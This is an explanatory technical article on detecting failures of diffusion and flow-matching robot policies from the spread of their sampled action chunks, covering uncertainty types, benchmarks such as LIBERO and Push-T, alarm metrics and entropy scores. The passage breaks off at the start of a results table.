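# Using the spread of sampled actions to warn of failures in diffusion and flow-based robot policies

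## How diffusion and flow policies choose actions

A robot policy is the controller that turns a robot's observations, usually camera images and joint positions and sometimes a written instruction, into its next movements. Many recent policies are generative, meaning that they draw actions at random from a learned probability distribution that depends on the observation. Running such a policy twice on the same camera image can therefore produce two different movements. A simple alarm could draw several movements at each step, measure how far apart they are (the sampling spread), and stop the robot when the spread is large.

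Two very different movements can both be right, and a policy can return the same wrong movement every time, so spread alone is an unreliable sign of failure. When it does warn of a bad action depends on where the randomness comes from and how the policy turns it into movement. Diffusion and flow-matching policies both learn from human demonstrations.

### Demonstrations and action chunks

In imitation learning, people operate the robot through a task many times, and engineers train a neural network to reproduce the demonstrated actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrated action from an observation. Its long-known weakness is that a small error moves the robot into a situation that no demonstrator showed, where the next error tends to be larger. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and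 colleagues, 2025) names these compounding errors and unexpected visual changes as causes of failure.

Current policies usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. In the usual notation, the policy predicts H actions, the robot executes the first h, and the policy runs again on a new observation. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses H = 16 and h = 8 on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, so a new chunk replaces the second half of the previous one. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start until success or the time limit, and consists of a series of these policy runs.

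Chunks keep the movement consistent. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential use of diffusion for robot control, points out that if a policy drew each action independently, consecutive actions could belong to different routes round an object, and the arm would jitter between them. A larger h keeps the robot on one plan for longer but makes it slower to react. An alarm that reads the chunks can also update only once every h actions, when a new chunk arrives.

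### Why these policies sample

A network that outputs a single action and is trained with squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions for each observation. The average is often fine, but it can fail when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If an obstacle is straight ahead, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0, which is where the obstacle is. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this effect as mode averaging and links it to suboptimal or unsafe behaviour in manipulation.

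When an observation allows several distinct valid actions, its action distribution is multimodal, and each valid action is a mode. ("Multimodal" also describes models that take in both images and text, but that is not the meaning here.) Römer, Kobras and colleagues observe that the modes in robot data are usually discrete. For example, the robot can pick up object A, B or C first, grasp from the side or from above, or pass an obstacle on the left or right. The number of modes varies between observations and is not known in advance.

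A generative policy represents the whole distribution of actions and draws one sample from it. Some samples go left, some go right, and few go down the middle. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) attributes the recent move from regression to generative policies to the variety in human demonstrations.

Chi and colleagues showed the effect on a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block across a table. From one position, the arm can go around either side of the block. Their diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each rollout. Two older methods favored one side, and a third failed to commit to either. Across 15 tasks, the diffusion policy beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average. That figure is for the whole design, including its action chunks and more stable training, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping several modes.

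### From noise to a finished chunk

Diffusion learns to remove noise. In training, the engineers take a demonstrated chunk, add Gaussian noise of a randomly chosen strength k, and train a network ε_θ to predict the noise they added. To produce an action, the policy starts from a chunk of pure noise, A^K, and repeats one update K times:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

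Here O is the observation, and α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule over the iterations. Each update subtracts some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, which lets a partly denoised chunk move from one mode to another. After K updates, the chunk A^0 goes to the robot. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 iterations but used a faster sampling method called DDIM to run only 10 on the real robot, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. In its common deterministic setting, DDIM adds no fresh noise during the updates.

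Flow matching reaches the same goal with simpler mathematics. Treat the whole chunk as one long vector: 16 actions of seven numbers each make a point in 112 dimensions. Let x_1 be a demonstrated chunk and x_0 a sample of Gaussian noise of the same size, and join them with a straight line:

$$x_s = s\,x_1 + (1-s)\,x_0$$

At s = 0 this is pure noise and at s = 1 it is the clean chunk. A point travelling along the line has the constant velocity x_1 − x_0, and the network learns to predict that velocity from x_s, s and the observation. But many lines, from many pairs of noise and chunk, pass through the same neighbourhood. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction at a point x is the average over all of them. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, write this average in two equivalent ways:

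$$v(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_s = x] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s = x] - x}{1-s}$$

The function v is the velocity field, and every expectation here also depends on the observation. The second form shows that the velocity points from the sample's current position toward the mean of all the chunks it could still become, at a speed that would get it there exactly at s = 1.

To generate a chunk, the policy draws x_0 and follows the field in n short straight moves, known as Euler steps:

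$$x_{s+1/n} = x_s + \tfrac{1}{n}\,v(x_s, s)$$

The points it passes through form the denoising path. Yu and colleagues use four steps.

The velocity is also an average, and averaging steered the robot into the obstacle earlier. A small calculation helps explain why that doesn't happen again here. Suppose the valid routes around the obstacle are at −1 and +1 and are equally common in the data. The mean endpoint is then tanh(s·x/(1−s)²). Starting from noise at x_0 = 0.8, four Euler steps go as follows.

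| s | Position | Mean endpoint | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | | |

At the start, the noise carries no information about the route, so the first step heads toward the obstacle. As s grows, the sample's position makes one endpoint more likely than the other. The average shifts toward that endpoint, and the sample turns around and ends on the right-hand route. A sample that starts at −0.8 follows the mirror-image path and ends at −1.

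Samples that start close to zero end less accurately. With the same four steps, x_0 = 0.1 ends at 0.80, short of the valid route, and about 8% of Gaussian draws start even closer to zero. The velocity field in this example is exact, so the error comes entirely from taking large steps. Large steps can therefore cause some of the spread that an alarm detects.

After a flow policy draws the initial noise x_0, every later step is deterministic, so two calls on the same observation differ only because of that noise. Diffusion with the full update also adds noise at each iteration. In both cases, the observation and the network's weights stay the same across draws, so sampling spread measures how much the action chunks from one fixed network vary because of the noise.

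A few designs do not start from Gaussian noise. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) constructs its starting point from the actions the robot has just executed, and *World Model for Robot Learning* also lists methods that start from visual features. For such policies, drawing new noise and comparing the resulting actions may not be meaningful unless the method is adapted.

### Policies that work this way

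Most of the large examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output actions. Typically, a pretrained vision-language model processes the images and text, and a smaller action head generates the chunk. *GR00T N1* (2025), for instance, pairs a vision-language module with a diffusion transformer (a transformer that does the denoising). Early VLAs produced actions through regression or classification. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) that the field has since largely converged on flow matching because it trains stably, has fairly fast inference and can represent many modes.

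The best-known family comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Its first model, π0, appeared in October 2024, followed by π0.5 in April 2025. The newest version the company lists by name is π0.7, from April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 joins a four-billion-parameter language model to an 860-million-parameter action expert. In October 2026 the company opened a service that lets customers adapt its latest models, but its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), gives no version number for them.

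NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1 model with a flow-matching loss and kept that loss for N1.5, according to *GR00T N1.5*. Yu and colleagues copied the action head of a later version, N1.7, for ScaleVLA and attached it to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. The newest version is GR00T 2, which Docca (2026) announced for NVIDIA as a world action model in *Practice Makes Precise* on 9 November 2026.

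World action models predict both what the cameras will see next and what the robot should do. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, describes GR00T 2 as producing future frames and actions together through one diffusion transformer, with weights and code planned for release in December. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) is a smaller model of the same type, with seven billion parameters and open weights.

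Some recent policies still use plain diffusion. *GR-VIP* (2026) generates speed and turning commands with a conditional diffusion model because demonstrations contain several valid ways to behave, and it replans as the robot moves.

Research on alarms lags slightly behind these releases. In July 2026, Rao and colleagues ran experiments on π0.5, GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA (which has a built-in world model) and SmolVLA (a compact VLA with 0.24 billion parameters in the version tested). Results on those models may or may not carry over to π0.7 or GR00T 2.

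### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the demonstrations, such as demonstrators taking different valid routes or closing the gripper at slightly different moments. Collecting more demonstrations will not remove this variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and the right additional data would reduce it.

Rao and colleagues plotted π0.5's denoising paths and their endpoints on LIBERO tasks. While the arm was approaching a mug, the next movement was obvious, and the paths ran almost straight to a tight cluster of endpoints. At the start of the grasp, when the gripper could close immediately or a little later, the paths bent toward separate groups of endpoints. They used this to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they used failures in which the arm had collided with something or begun to jitter.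 These states were out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the paths curved sharply to widely scattered endpoints.

Both kinds of uncertainty spread the samples out. The shape of the spread may differ, since the plots show separate clumps in one case and a loose cloud in the other. But they show only a few selected states, reduced from many dimensions to two, and an unfamiliar situation won't necessarily produce a loose cloud.

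At the obstacle, the policy can produce identical sets of samples for two different reasons. In one room, half the demonstrators went left and half went right, and the policy has learned that split. In another room, the obstacle is unlike any in the training data, and the network, extrapolating, happens to send half of the noise to each side. More demonstrations would change the policy's behaviour only in the second room, but no amount of resampling from this one policy will reveal that. In their 2026 paper, Römer and colleagues state formally that the entropy of a single model's output mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. To separate the two, they compare several models trained on the same data.

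Sampled actions sometimes spread widely even in successful rollouts. In their 2025 paper, Römer and colleagues attribute this to diverse and sometimes clumsy demonstrations, and they warn that the variance of the sampled actions alone is a poor measure of uncertainty. An alarm based only on spread would go off whenever the robot had several reasonable options, stopping many robots that were doing fine.

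A narrow spread does not guarantee safety. Rao and colleagues define a policy as maximally certain about an observation when every draw of noise ends at the same chunk. The chunk doesn't have to be correct, so a policy that produces the same reach for the wrong mug on every draw is maximally certain, and its movements can look smooth and sensible. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues likewise point out that large robot policies often execute erratic actions with high confidence when the scene is unfamiliar. An alarm that measures only spread would miss a failure in which all the samples agree on the wrong mug.

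## Deciding what the alarm should predict and how to score it

A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong mug will fail its task, but its camera image may look ordinary and it may break nothing. Whether an alarm should sound, and when, depends on what the alarm is supposed to predict. Papers often merge four targets:

- an unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) observation
- eventual task failure, at any point up to the time limit
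- a failure about to happen
- physical harm, such as a collision or a broken limit on force

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to close a box with three lids, then tested it on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, where it still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how far the robot's visual input lay from familiar examples raised an alarm in all of those successes. The boxes were unfamiliar, but stopping the robot would have achieved nothing. The same policy also failed 9% of the time with familiar boxes, so a familiar view doesn't guarantee success. Römer and colleagues (2025) therefore sort test rollouts by both familiarity and outcome. A score that is higher for successes in unfamiliar scenes than for failures in familiar ones mostly measures novelty.

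Predicting that a rollout will eventually fail is also different from predicting that it is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a detector trained on the internal activations of VLAs, describes rollouts that look fine until time runs out and policies that freeze but may then recover, so a visible problem need not end in task failure. On LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of the failures of π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens) after only one time step. The robot has barely moved by then, so the detector is probably responding to a hard task or an awkward starting position. Such an early warning could help an operator decide whether to start the task, but not when to stop the robot.

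Agia and colleagues point out that a policy may succeed in closing the box but damage the lids. They define failure by task completion alone, so an alarm over the damaged lids would count as a false alarm.

### The test beds

Push-T is a block-pushing task from Chi and colleagues. A rollout succeeds if the T-shaped block overlaps its target by more than 90% within 300 steps. Agia and colleagues changed the block's size and proportions to cause failures, and the policy typically got stuck with the T on the target but turned the wrong way. The block can be pushed to the target by many routes, so Push-T tests whether an alarm works when the policy's action distribution is multimodal.

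LIBERO has four standard suites of ten tasks each. Alarm studies often use LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks. The simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, while failed rollouts run to the time limit. This difference in length can badly distort scores.

Current policies also rarely fail on LIBERO. A policy that succeeds in 97% of 500 rollouts fails 15 times, so each failure changes the true positive rate by almost seven percentage points. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a related benchmark, LIBERO-Occ, to get enough failures.

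RoboCasa-365 simulates household kitchens and is much harder. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran nine policies on 18 types of contact-heavy task, such as turning on a microwave. Success rates ranged from 32% to 82%.

### What "unsafe" should mean

The alarm studies above label task outcomes. Fan and colleagues instead label physical violations in unmodified LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks. They count a rollout as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, a bystander object moves more than 5 millimetres, or an object tilts more than 15 degrees while the robot carries it. They drop any rule the robot must break to complete the task, such as the tilt limit when a bottle has to go into a wine rack.

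Fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18–28% of rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of successful rollouts included a rule violation. Across 18,000 rollouts from both benchmarks, 22% of successes and 58% of failures included one. Because successes far outnumbered failures, these figures imply that about two-thirds of the rollouts with a violation were successes, which a perfect alarm for task failure would not flag.

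How worrying this is depends on the thresholds. Nudging a neighbouring object by 6 millimetres hardly counts as an accident, and simulated contact forces are approximate. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule is more likely the cause than any one policy. Still, in a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

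Force violations would also be hard to catch in time. In a typical violating rollout, the force stayed over the limit for one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, with little build-up beforehand. An alarm that updates once per action chunk could easily come after the impact, unless it can detect the danger from the planned actions.

Whether a collision leads to task failure can depend on the simulator's rules. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) tested a collision guard on robots that navigate by written instructions. When collisions blocked the robot's motion, the guard raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. When the robot could slide along obstacles, as many navigation tests allow, the guard didn't change success rates but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 points. For manipulation, *VLSA* (2025) reports collision avoidance and task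 success separately on the SafeLIBERO benchmark.

A detector's score on task failure therefore doesn't show how well it predicts collisions. The word "unsafe" is best kept for a named and measured violation. An alarm tested only against task outcomes is a task-failure alarm, even if some of those failures might be dangerous.

### Erratic failures and failures of progress

Agia and colleagues divide task failures by how the policy behaves. In an erratic failure, successive plans conflict. For example, the robot heads left of an obstacle, then right, and may hit it. In a failure of progress, the plans agree but don't complete the task. The robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place. Reaching for the wrong mug is also a failure of progress.

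The Sentinel monitor pairs two detectors. STAC looks for erratic behaviour by comparing the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, and a vision-language model checks video of the robot for lack of progress. STAC caught 99% of failures in box-closing tests where the policy mostly failed erratically. It caught 44% when changes to the scene mainly caused the policy to fail by not making progress.

That 44% combines results from two tasks. STAC caught 65% of such failures in box closing but only 12% when the robot had to cover an object with a cloth. In the cloth task, the policy usually let go too early, and it can plan an early release quite consistently.

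Agia and colleagues argue that erratic failures need a fast alarm, while failures of progress can wait. That seems right for a stalled arm but less convincing for one that presses steadily into a shelf, which is consistent behaviour and might even complete the task. They concede that the two categories may not cover every failure. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), keeps the division.

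### When a failure begins

To judge whether an alarm came early, someone has to mark the failure onset. Podolinsky and colleagues place it when the mistake that caused the failure first becomes apparent or, if no mistake stands out, when a human operator would take over. They used Gemini to label it from video, at about one cent per failed rollout. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected rollouts frame by frame and marked the first step at which the robot no longer made meaningful progress.

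It is easy to tell when a robot drops a pot, but harder to say when a frozen arm has failed. The annotators for *SAFE* marked a failure only after the policy had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried a grasp a few times. Suppose an arm freezes at 10 seconds and an alarm sounds at 12. Ma and colleagues' rule puts the failure at 10 seconds, so the alarm is two seconds late. If an annotator gives the arm until 14 seconds to recover, the same alarm is two seconds early. Early-detection figures are therefore not directly comparable between papers that use different rules for timing failures, even on the same benchmark.

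Onset labels also let researchers score a detector at individual time steps. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, labelled every step after the onset as a failure and measured how well a detector's scores separated those steps from the rest. This avoids labelling the normal beginning of a failed rollout as failure, a practice Ma and colleagues criticise. But it rewards recognising a failure rather than predicting one, because a high score just before the onset counts as an error.

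### Scoring an alarm

This example uses eight invented rollouts of one task with a limit of 100 steps. As in LIBERO, a successful rollout ends when the robot finishes the task. A monitor sounds an alarm when its score passes 0.5. A timer takes no input from the robot and sounds an alarm at step 100 if the rollout is still running.

| Rollout | Outcome | Last step | Failure onset | Monitor's peak score | Monitor's alarm | Timer's alarm |
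|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | Failure | 100 | 60 | 0.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | Failure | 100 | 50 | 0.7 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | Failure | 100 | 80 | 0.4 | None | 100 |
| 5 | Success | 55 | – | 0.3 | None | None |
| 6 | Success | 62 | – | 0.6 | 20 | None |
| 7 | Success | 70 | – | 0.2 | None | None |
| 8 | Success | 90 | – | 0.1 | None | None |

The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm sounds. The false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it sounds, even briefly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of successful rollouts with no alarm, so failures and successes count equally even when one is rare.

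ROC-AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing gives 0.5. In this example, the monitor correctly ranks 15 of the 16 pairs of failed and successful rollouts, and only the pair of rollouts 4 and 6 is in the wrong order.

Detection time is the fraction of the time limit that passes before the alarm, averaged over failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues include only the failures that the detector caught, so a detector can look faster by missing the ones it would have caught late. *SAFE* gives a missed failure a detection time of 1.

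Römer and colleagues also propose timestep-wise accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms. If d_i is the detection time for failed rollout i, it is

$$\text{TWA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_\text{fail}}\sum_{i\ \text{caught}}(1-d_i) + 1 - \text{false alarm rate}\right)$$

The early true positive rate, which Podolinsky and colleagues use, is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm sounds at or before the onset.

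| Measure | Monitor | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| False alarm rate | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Detection time, caught failures only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Detection time, misses counted as 1 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Timestep-wise accuracy | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Early true positive rate | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The timer gets a perfect score on the first four measures, but it is useless because the rollout is over by the time it sounds. Timestep-wise accuracy barely reveals this problem. The timer scores 0.50, but so would a detector that never sounds or one that sounds at the very start of every rollout, so small differences above 0.50 deserve some suspicion.

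The early true positive rate separates the two detectors clearly, but a detector that sounded an alarm at the start of every rollout would score a perfect 1.00, so this metric needs to be reported with a false alarm rate. Podolinsky and colleagues plot one against the other and take the area under the curve up to a false alarm rate of 40%, divided by 0.4 so that a perfect detector scores 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues fix the false alarm rate at 5% and report the true positive rate at different points in the rollout.

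*SAFE* notes that on LIBERO the timer, whose score is the elapsed time, would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, it scores every rollout of a task at the step where the shortest one ends. In the example that is step 55, where elapsed time is the same for all eight rollouts and the timer's ROC-AUC drops to 0.5. The drawback is that rollouts 2 and 4 still count as failures, although nothing has visibly gone wrong in either by then.

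A milder version of the problem affects scores that add up over a whole rollout, as STAC's does. Römer and colleagues found that such scores catch failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. When successful rollouts also reach the time limit, timing alone can't distinguish them from failures. Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o single images of the box-closing task, and it reported failure at the time limit whether or not the lids were closed, so it caught every failure but also raised a false alarm in every success.

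An operator will also want to know how likely an alarm is to be real, and that depends on how often the policy fails. With p as the share of rollouts that fail, Podolinsky and colleagues apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FAR}}$$

If a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false alarm rate (FAR) of 10%, 90% of its alarms are real on a test set split evenly between successes and failures, like the 600 rollouts that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. But π0.5 failed in only 3.4% of Fan and colleagues' LIBERO rollouts. At that failure rate, 24% of the alarms are real, and about three out of four stops would interrupt a robot that was going to succeed.

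## Measuring the spread of sampled actions

An alarm based on the spread of sampled actions needs no training and no examples of failure, because the policy supplies the samples. It does need a measure of how far apart the samples are. Variance, the most obvious measure, can be higher when a robot has two good routes round an obstacle than when its sampled actions all point roughly toward the obstacle, even though the second case is riskier.

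### Preparing the samples

The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold the observation fixed and draw K action chunks, each from fresh noise.
2. Choose what to compare, such as joint commands or the positions the gripper would pass through.
3. Rescale the dimensions so that their units are comparable.
4. Compute one score from the K chunks.

*SAFE* uses 10 chunks per call, while Römer and colleagues (2025) draw between 30 and 256, depending on the task. With few samples, a rare option may appear in one call and not the next, so the score can jump even though the policy's distribution hasn't changed. If a policy takes a certain route 10% of the time, ten samples miss it in 35% of calls, and 32 samples miss it in 3%. Agia and colleagues found that tasks with more multimodal actions need larger batches, and used 256 chunks for Push-T but 32 for box closing.

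The second step matters because an arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in the same place with the elbow in many different positions, so joint commands can vary a lot while the gripper does much the same thing. Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating where each sampled chunk would take the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm). They argue that a spread in these positions reflects real uncertainty about which path to take, while a spread in joint velocities may be unrelated to the task. Adding the end-effector's orientation didn't improve their results. But positions leave out the gripper command, so their spread can be small even when some samples open the gripper and others keep it closed.

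The spread can also be measured over only part of the chunk. For STAC, their comparison of consecutive plans, Agia and colleagues suggest using fewer future steps if the end of the chunk varies a lot. However, two routes round an obstacle may only separate near the end, so leaving out the last steps could miss the difference between them.

Rescaling the action dimensions before adding their variances is easy to overlook, but without it one dimension can dominate the total. Suppose the sampled positions have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and half the samples open the gripper (+1) and half close it (−1). If position is measured in metres, it adds 0.0001 to the variance and the gripper adds 1, which is 10,000 times as much. Dividing each dimension by its usual range in successful rollouts puts them on a common scale. This is still a judgement, because it treats the difference between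 opening and closing the gripper as equal to the full width of the workspace.

Each call to the policy gives one score. Agia and colleagues add up the scores from the start of the rollout, and Römer and colleagues add up only the most recent ones.

### Four scores

Total variance treats each chunk as one long vector and adds up the variances of all its entries. This sum is the trace of the covariance matrix, meaning the sum of its diagonal. For chunks A_1 to A_K with mean Ā, it is

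$$V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert A_k-\bar{A}\rVert^2$$

V also equals half the average squared distance between two different samples, so two valid routes that are far apart raise it as much as two mistakes that are equally far apart.

The largest pairwise distance looks only at the two samples that differ most:

$$D_{\max} = \max_{j<k}\lVert A_j-A_k\rVert$$

The largest distance between any two samples detects rare options well. If ten samples fall at −1 and +1, this distance is 2 whether they split five to five or nine to one, but the variance is 64% lower for the uneven split. However, one stray sample can determine the score. The score also grows with the number of samples, K. For a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the expected distance between the two most distant samples is 3.1 standard deviations with 10 samples and 5.0 with 100, so a threshold chosen for one K doesn't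 apply to another.

Cluster entropy groups similar chunks and then ignores how far apart the groups are. If cluster c holds a share p_c of the samples, the score is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy is 0 when all K samples fall into one cluster and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every sample has its own cluster. *SAFE* adapts the idea from research on language models, where answers with the same meaning form a cluster. Robot actions have no such natural grouping, so the method uses a distance limit. It starts with each action chunk in its own cluster and keeps merging the most similar clusters until the next merger would exceed the limit. For π0, the researchers tried eight limits between 0.01 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on the tuning tasks.

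Action-chunk entropy, which Römer and colleagues developed for their FIPER alarm, uses a grid instead of clusters. For each dimension d, they find the range R_d of the actions in a set of successful rollouts and make each cell αR_d wide, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. They then take each future step of the chunk separately, count how many of the K sampled positions fall into each cell, and add up the entropies of all the steps:

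$$s = -\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c} p_c^{\,i}\,\log_2 p_c^{\,i}$$

Here p_c^i is the fraction of samples in cell c at step i. The cells are boxes in space, so two samples fall in the same cell only if they are close in every dimension.

Römer and colleagues give each step its own grid because a single grid over the whole chunk would need far too many samples. For the 112-dimensional chunk described earlier, even two cells per dimension would make about 5 × 10³³ cells.

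Binning discards some information about how far apart the samples are. Two positions in the same cell count as identical, and two positions in different cells count as equally different whether they are 5 or 50 centimetres apart. Ignoring distance is useful here because two valid routes then don't score higher just for being far apart.

Binning each step separately has a more serious drawback, because it loses the information about which later position followed which earlier one. Take a chunk of two steps, each of which goes left or right. One policy goes left twice in half its samples and right twice in the other half. Another chooses between left and right independently at each step, with equal probability, so half its chunks change direction. Both policies' samples split evenly at each step, so both score 2 bits. An entropy over whole chunks would give the first policy 1 bit and the second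 2 bits.

The effect grows with the length of the chunk. A single choice between two steady routes has 1 bit of entropy, but it can score 16 bits over 16 steps if the routes are in different cells from the start. Action-chunk entropy therefore still penalises a robot for having two good routes.

### Two good routes against none

The earlier example had an obstacle at 0 and valid routes at −1 and +1. Here, each chunk is a single number, and there are three hypothetical policies. The first takes each route half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each. The second has no clear route, and its samples form one broad cluster around the obstacle with a standard deviation of 0.5. The third aims straight at the obstacle every time, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

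About 95% of the first policy's samples land within 0.1 of a valid route, compared with 4% of the second's, but the first policy has the higher variance. Its variance is the variance within each mode plus the squared distance from each mode to the overall mean, or 0.05² + 1² = 1.0025. The second policy's variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

Differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities, measures how much room a distribution fills, however far apart its parts are. For a density p and for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it is

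$$h = -\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx, \qquad h_{\text{Gauss}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$$

The broad cluster has an entropy of 0.73 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A single narrow mode has an entropy of −1.58 nats, and splitting the samples evenly between two well-separated narrow modes adds ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of about −0.88. Negative values are normal for narrow distributions. Only the order matters, and entropy correctly ranks the broad cluster above the two narrow modes.

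| Score | Two good routes | No clear route | Straight at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Largest distance, 10 samples | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Largest distance, 100 samples | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Differential entropy (nats) | −0.88 | 0.73 | −1.58 |
| Binned entropy, 32 samples, cells 0.25 wide (bits) | About 1 | About 3 | 0 |

Ranking by the largest distance puts the first two policies in the wrong order with 10 samples and the right order with 100. This is luck, since more draws reach further into the tails of the broad cluster.

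The practical versions of entropy also depend on their settings. With cells 2 units wide, the two good routes still score 1 bit, and the broad cluster can't score more than that. Cluster entropy can even give the safe policy a higher score than the confused one. If the distance limit is loose enough to keep the broad cluster in one piece but still separates the two routes, the confused policy scores 0 and the safe one scores 0.69. Users therefore need to know roughly how precise a good action is before they choose the cell width or distance limit.

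### When entropy misleads

Entropy also rises when a robot has many good options. With M equally likely routes, each as narrow as before, the entropy is −1.58 + ln M. It matches the confused policy's entropy at ten routes and exceeds it at eleven. A robot choosing among eleven identical mugs, with a precise reach for each, could therefore look more likely to fail than one drifting toward an obstacle.

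A single valid option can have the same effect if precision doesn't matter. When an arm crosses open space, demonstrators follow slightly different lines, and the policy learns that variation. One harmless mode with a standard deviation of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.91 nats, again higher than the confused policy's. Whether a spread of 0.6 is harmless depends on what is near the arm, which the samples alone don't show.

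False alarms were common when Römer and colleagues tested action-chunk entropy on its own. Across five tasks, it caught 92% of failures but also raised an alarm in 44% of successful rollouts. The false alarm rate ranged from 36% when a robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape to 57% on Push-T. Part of this is due to the test conditions, since the researchers used the most sensitive of their three types of threshold and many of the test rollouts involved unfamiliar objects or positions. Their full method, FIPER, raises an alarm only when entropy is high and the observations also look unfamiliar.

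Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, object to sampling for a similar reason, because diverse samples may reflect either several valid actions or unpredictable control. They train the action head of a VLA to output a variance with each velocity, which estimates how far the demonstrated velocity is likely to be from the predicted one. The model then follows the denoising path from one noise sample and carries the variance forward from step to step, starting at zero, so the score doesn't include differences between noise samples.

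On real-robot tasks, Lou and colleagues issued a warning when this variance rose faster than a threshold, which they set to give a 10% false alarm rate on successful rollouts. Warnings came 1.54 seconds before failure on average, which may be enough time to stop an arm.

The learned variance probably doesn't remove the problem of valid alternatives, though. At the first denoising step, before the sample has moved toward either route, the demonstrated velocities point to both sides. Their variance equals that of the demonstrated actions, which is 1.0025 for the two good routes. The sample can move toward one route in later steps, but the variance from the first step is already in the score. Lou and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

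### When the samples agree on the wrong action

The policy that drives straight at the obstacle has the lowest score on every measure in the table, so an alarm based on any of them would rate it the safest of the three. Drawing more samples would not correct this, because they would also be close together.

A threshold for unusually low spread wouldn't solve this, because a good policy also produces a narrow cluster of samples when there is only one sensible action, such as moving straight toward a mug. In the example, a policy that always takes the route at +1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same variance and entropy as the one that hits the obstacle. The alarm needs some information about the scene or the task to tell them apart.

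### Results by component

*SAFE* reports variance separately for translation, rotation and the gripper. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, multiplied by 100 so that random guessing scores 50. SimplerEnv recreates real-robot scenes in simulation, and the π0 tested there is an independent reimplementation. The ± values are standard deviations over three runs, each with a different split of seen and unseen tasks.

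| Score | π0, LIBERO | π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | π0-FAST, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
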